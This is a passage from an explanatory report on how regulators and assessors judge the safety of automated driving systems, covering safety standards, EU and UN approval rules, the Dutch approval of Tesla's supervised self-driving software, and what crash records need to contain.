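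An assessor should also ask whether the claimed performance is safe enough. At 20 occupied crossings an hour, a vehicle that stops late once in 1,000 encounters will stop late about once every 50 hours. A thousand of these vehicles, each driving ten hours a day, would make about 200 late stops daily. A safety case that claims this rate should probably fail, even if the evidence for the claim is perfect.

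Several findings should lead an assessor to reject a case until the manufacturer has dealt with them:

- A counterexample from inside the stated domain also occurs on the real vehicle.
- The manufacturer presents a proof about a surrogate as a proof about the network that drives.
- It calculates a failure rate from tests that a search selected.
- It weakened a property until the proof succeeded and left out the failed versions.
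- The evidence comes from an earlier software version, and nobody has analysed the differences.
- An operator relies on stated reasons that do not change when testers remove their supposed cause.
- The vehicle cannot tell when it has left its domain.

### What the standards ask

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. It suits the claim about the brakes, because a broken brake controller is a malfunction. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction because the intended function is not good enough, such as when a network works as designed but overlooks a pedestrian in the dark. Its users look for the conditions that trigger unsafe behaviour, and a rule learned from failed tests, such as "at night and above 49 km/h, the vehicle stops late", describes such a condition directly.

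ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts both approaches to AI components in road vehicles. AMLAS, a method from the University of York, explains in more detail how to argue that a machine-learned component is safe. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Engineers could use it for the crossing to turn "the vehicle sees the pedestrian" into a measurable requirement, such as the 5 m limit on distance errors, and then to justify the training and test data.

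UL 4600, first published in 2020, concerns the safety case for the whole vehicle. It lets the developer choose the methods but lists topics that the case has to address, and it calls for independent assessment. None of these documents appears to require if-then explanations, but a rule can serve as evidence under any of them if someone has checked it.

### Type approval in the European Union

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards. In the EU, an authority has to approve a vehicle type before anyone can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the terms for fully automated vehicles that operate in a defined area, on a fixed route or in a car park. According to *EU ADS Type Approval* (2026), an amendment this year began to lift the limit on production numbers for automated valet parking.

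As published in 2022, the regulation requires a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in full view at up to 5 km/h. Whether the crossing rule's 30 m threshold is enough for this depends on the braking delay. For pedestrians who step out, the regulation uses a formula that assumes 0.1 seconds before braking starts and another 0.3 seconds to reach 6 m/s². On those figures, a vehicle stops from 60 km/h in about 27 m, so the threshold is long enough. The half-second delay in the crossing example effectively adds a quarter of a second, which increases the stopping distance to 31.5 m and makes the threshold too short.

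Explanations belong mainly in the documents that the manufacturer submits. The manufacturer has to list every variable that the automated driving system (ADS) senses and describe "how each variable affects the ADS behaviour". A rule set could do this well for a planner that uses a dozen facts. For a network that drives from camera images, the variables are pixels, and describing each one would be useless. The approval authority also spot-checks whether the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the vehicle implements it. The manufacturer keeps the detailed hazard analysis but has to let the authority inspect it.

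Eriksson (2026), in *A Laboratory on the Road*, argues that scenario-based testing under the regulation evaluates the system's overall behaviour rather than the mechanisms of its components. He concludes that approval never resolves the uncertainty, which carries over into on-road tests and monitoring after sale, making the public subjects in an extended experiment. The documentation requirements do cover mechanisms, which slightly qualifies his point about testing, but the authority's own tests check only the vehicle's behaviour.

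### The UN rules and the AI Act

In June 2026 a UN forum approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that one, the UN Regulation, binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan, while the other, the Global Technical Regulation, is a template that countries such as the United States and China may adopt. The UN Regulation is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do.

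Both texts require a safety case showing that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers must also report serious incidents once the vehicles are in use. Unlike most vehicle rules, the texts rely more on the safety case and monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

How this will work for end-to-end networks is unsettled. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider specific requirements for them. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's concerns include limited insight into how such systems decide, results that are hard to reproduce, and difficulty finding the root cause of an accident.

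The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output, but under the text adopted in 2024, this duty does not apply directly to vehicles that fall under type-approval law. The Commission only has to take the duty into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions covers a list of uses such as hiring and credit, so an injured pedestrian could not use it to demand the reason a car failed to brake.

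### The dispute over Tesla's approval

In April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a system that steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible. The regulation on fully automated vehicles does not apply because this is a driver-assistance system. The system needs an exemption from existing rules, and that exemption is valid only in the Netherlands until other countries accept it or the EU authorises it.

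RDW reports that it examined the system for more than a year and a half on a test track and public roads, and that correct use improves road safety. It has not published how it reached that conclusion. *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data Secret* (Kirkham and Mannes, 2026) cites emails, obtained through a public-records request, that show Tesla pressing for confidentiality since late 2024. RDW told Kirkham and Mannes that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets.

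The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, replies in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports RDW's safety claim. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, it also complains that the committee deciding on the exemption meets in private and gives outside groups no formal chance to ask questions.

Outsiders can still observe what the cars do. They can film them, read about the two US investigations into the American version, and measure whether they keep to the speed limit. *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (Vimal, 2026) reports that the Swedish transport authority urged the EU to reject the software unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. In November RDW approved changes that cut how far the cars may exceed the limit from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla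 FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). On a road with a 50 km/h limit, that lowers the maximum speed from 75 to 55 km/h. With the crossing example's delay and braking, the stopping distance falls from 47 m to 27 m. Both the problem and the change could be checked without understanding the network.

Outsiders cannot inspect RDW's pass criteria, its test results or the safety argument, so they cannot tell whether RDW ever tested the software with a pedestrian at an unlit crossing. American statistics do not make up for this missing evidence. Kirkham and Mannes cite a Reuters report that Tesla had shared inflated US safety data with several regulators, though RDW answered that it did not rely on that data. RDW adds that the European and American software are not comparable. If so, the American safety record, good or bad, is weak evidence about the European version.

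EU governments remain divided over approving Tesla's driver-assistance software, now called Tesla Assisted Driving according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026) reports that Germany's transport minister supports fast approval across the EU. By late November, Prior (2026), in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval*, counted 12 of the 27 member states in favour, three short of the number required. A vote could come on 15 December (ETSC, 2026).

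### Explanations or safety records

Some people regard explanations as necessary evidence for approval. Others think that only a vehicle's safety record counts.

The argument for judging a vehicle by its driving record is that its actions can harm people, whatever the reasons behind them. Examiners license human drivers by watching them drive, without examining how they make decisions. Explanations can also mislead, because a model can plan well while the text it produces has little effect on the plan. A requirement to explain might favour a simpler planner that drives worse. Driving records can show risk before anyone dies, through warning signs such as short following distances. The European Commission has tested such signs on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where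 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Explanations are useful in a safety case partly because demonstrating safety through driving alone takes too long. The 2022 regulation suggests one death per 10 million hours of operation as a possible target. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours without a death. A fleet of 3,000 vehicles driving ten hours a day would need 1,000 days, and its software would change many times before then. A driving record is also weak evidence about situations that have not yet occurred. The Uber software did not account for pedestrians away from crossings, and anyone who read its rules could have found this gap before the Tempe crash.

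A long driving record with the same software on the same roads is better evidence of a fleet's overall safety than explanations are, and no explanation should outweigh a bad record. Explanations are most useful when the record is short, as with a new software version, a new city or a rare hazard, and after a crash, when someone has to decide what to fix. They should be given weight only if they have passed tests like those in the table of evidence. Requiring explanations from every vehicle without testing them would mostly produce text that is plausible but not shown to be accurate.

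### Checks to repeat after an update

The 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to change a unit's software identification when an update alters its function. A safety case helps engineers decide what else to do, because they can use it to trace which claims relied on the old version.

| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The perception network | Perception tests across the whole domain, scenario runs, and checks that "pedestrian" still means the same thing |
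| The planner | The proof, every rule that explained a single decision, the surrogate and the scenario runs |
| The speed cap or the permitted roads | The stopping-distance calculation, perception tests at the new speeds, and any proof that assumed the old limits |
| The model that writes the reasons | Tests of whether the reasons match and influence the plan; driving tests too, if the text feeds the planner |
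| Cameras, tyres or brakes | Perception or braking measurements on the new parts |

A proof about the planner remains valid when the perception network is replaced, as long as the planner and its list of facts stay the same. An end-to-end network has no boundary between perception and planning, so any retraining can change any behaviour, and the engineers have to repeat all the assurance work.

Manufacturers should first retest each update on the counterexamples that earlier versions failed, since an update can bring back an old fault. They also need to test it on a fresh random sample, because developers may have trained on those counterexamples. This is manageable for the crossing. A vehicle that meets 20 occupied crossings an hour would need about 290 hours to collect 5,850 encounters, and 100 vehicles could collect them in about three hours. The 30 million hours needed for deaths are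 out of reach for any single release, so manufacturers have to argue that older evidence still applies. To do so, they need some account of what the update changed inside the system.

### What a crash record has to contain

After a crash, an investigator may find a log entry such as "braking for pedestrian" and need to know whether to believe it.

| Question | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Did the model act for the stated reason? | The model's exact inputs, its weights and software version, any random seeds, and the explanation as the vehicle produced it at the time |
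| Were the stated facts true of the road? | Raw camera, lidar and radar data, and the object list with every change of classification |
| Was the action safe? | Speed, steering and braking, both as ordered and as carried out, and the condition of the road |

The investigator can replay the crash using the model's inputs and software. If the replay does not reproduce the planned trajectory, the record is incomplete or the system behaves partly at random. If the replay matches, the investigator can remove the pedestrian from the inputs and see whether the vehicle still brakes.

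The 2022 regulation requires much less. The vehicle has to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre or a detected collision, with the date, position, software version and, "as appropriate", the reason. It does not have to store the object list or any images. The list of events does not include ordinary braking for a pedestrian or a failure to brake. Any reason in the log comes from the same software that the investigator is questioning, so it still has to be tested.

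The regulation requires logged times to be accurate only to within one second, and a car at 50 km/h travels 14 m in that time. In the Tempe crash, the last two changes of classification came 0.3 seconds apart. The regulation requires the log to preserve the order of events this close together, but not the interval between them.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a May 2026 proposal that would extend the UN rules to require stored images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. That would have covered the whole 5.6 seconds in which the Uber vehicle detected Elaine Herzberg. An investigator could tell from the images alone whether a pedestrian was there, but would also need the other sensor data and the original software for a replay.

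Investigators also need access to the record. The US National Transportation Safety Board could publish a second-by-second account of the Tempe crash because it had access to Uber's data. ETSC notes in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that Europe has no equivalent body, and it has called for independent investigations whose findings other manufacturers, regulators and the public can read.
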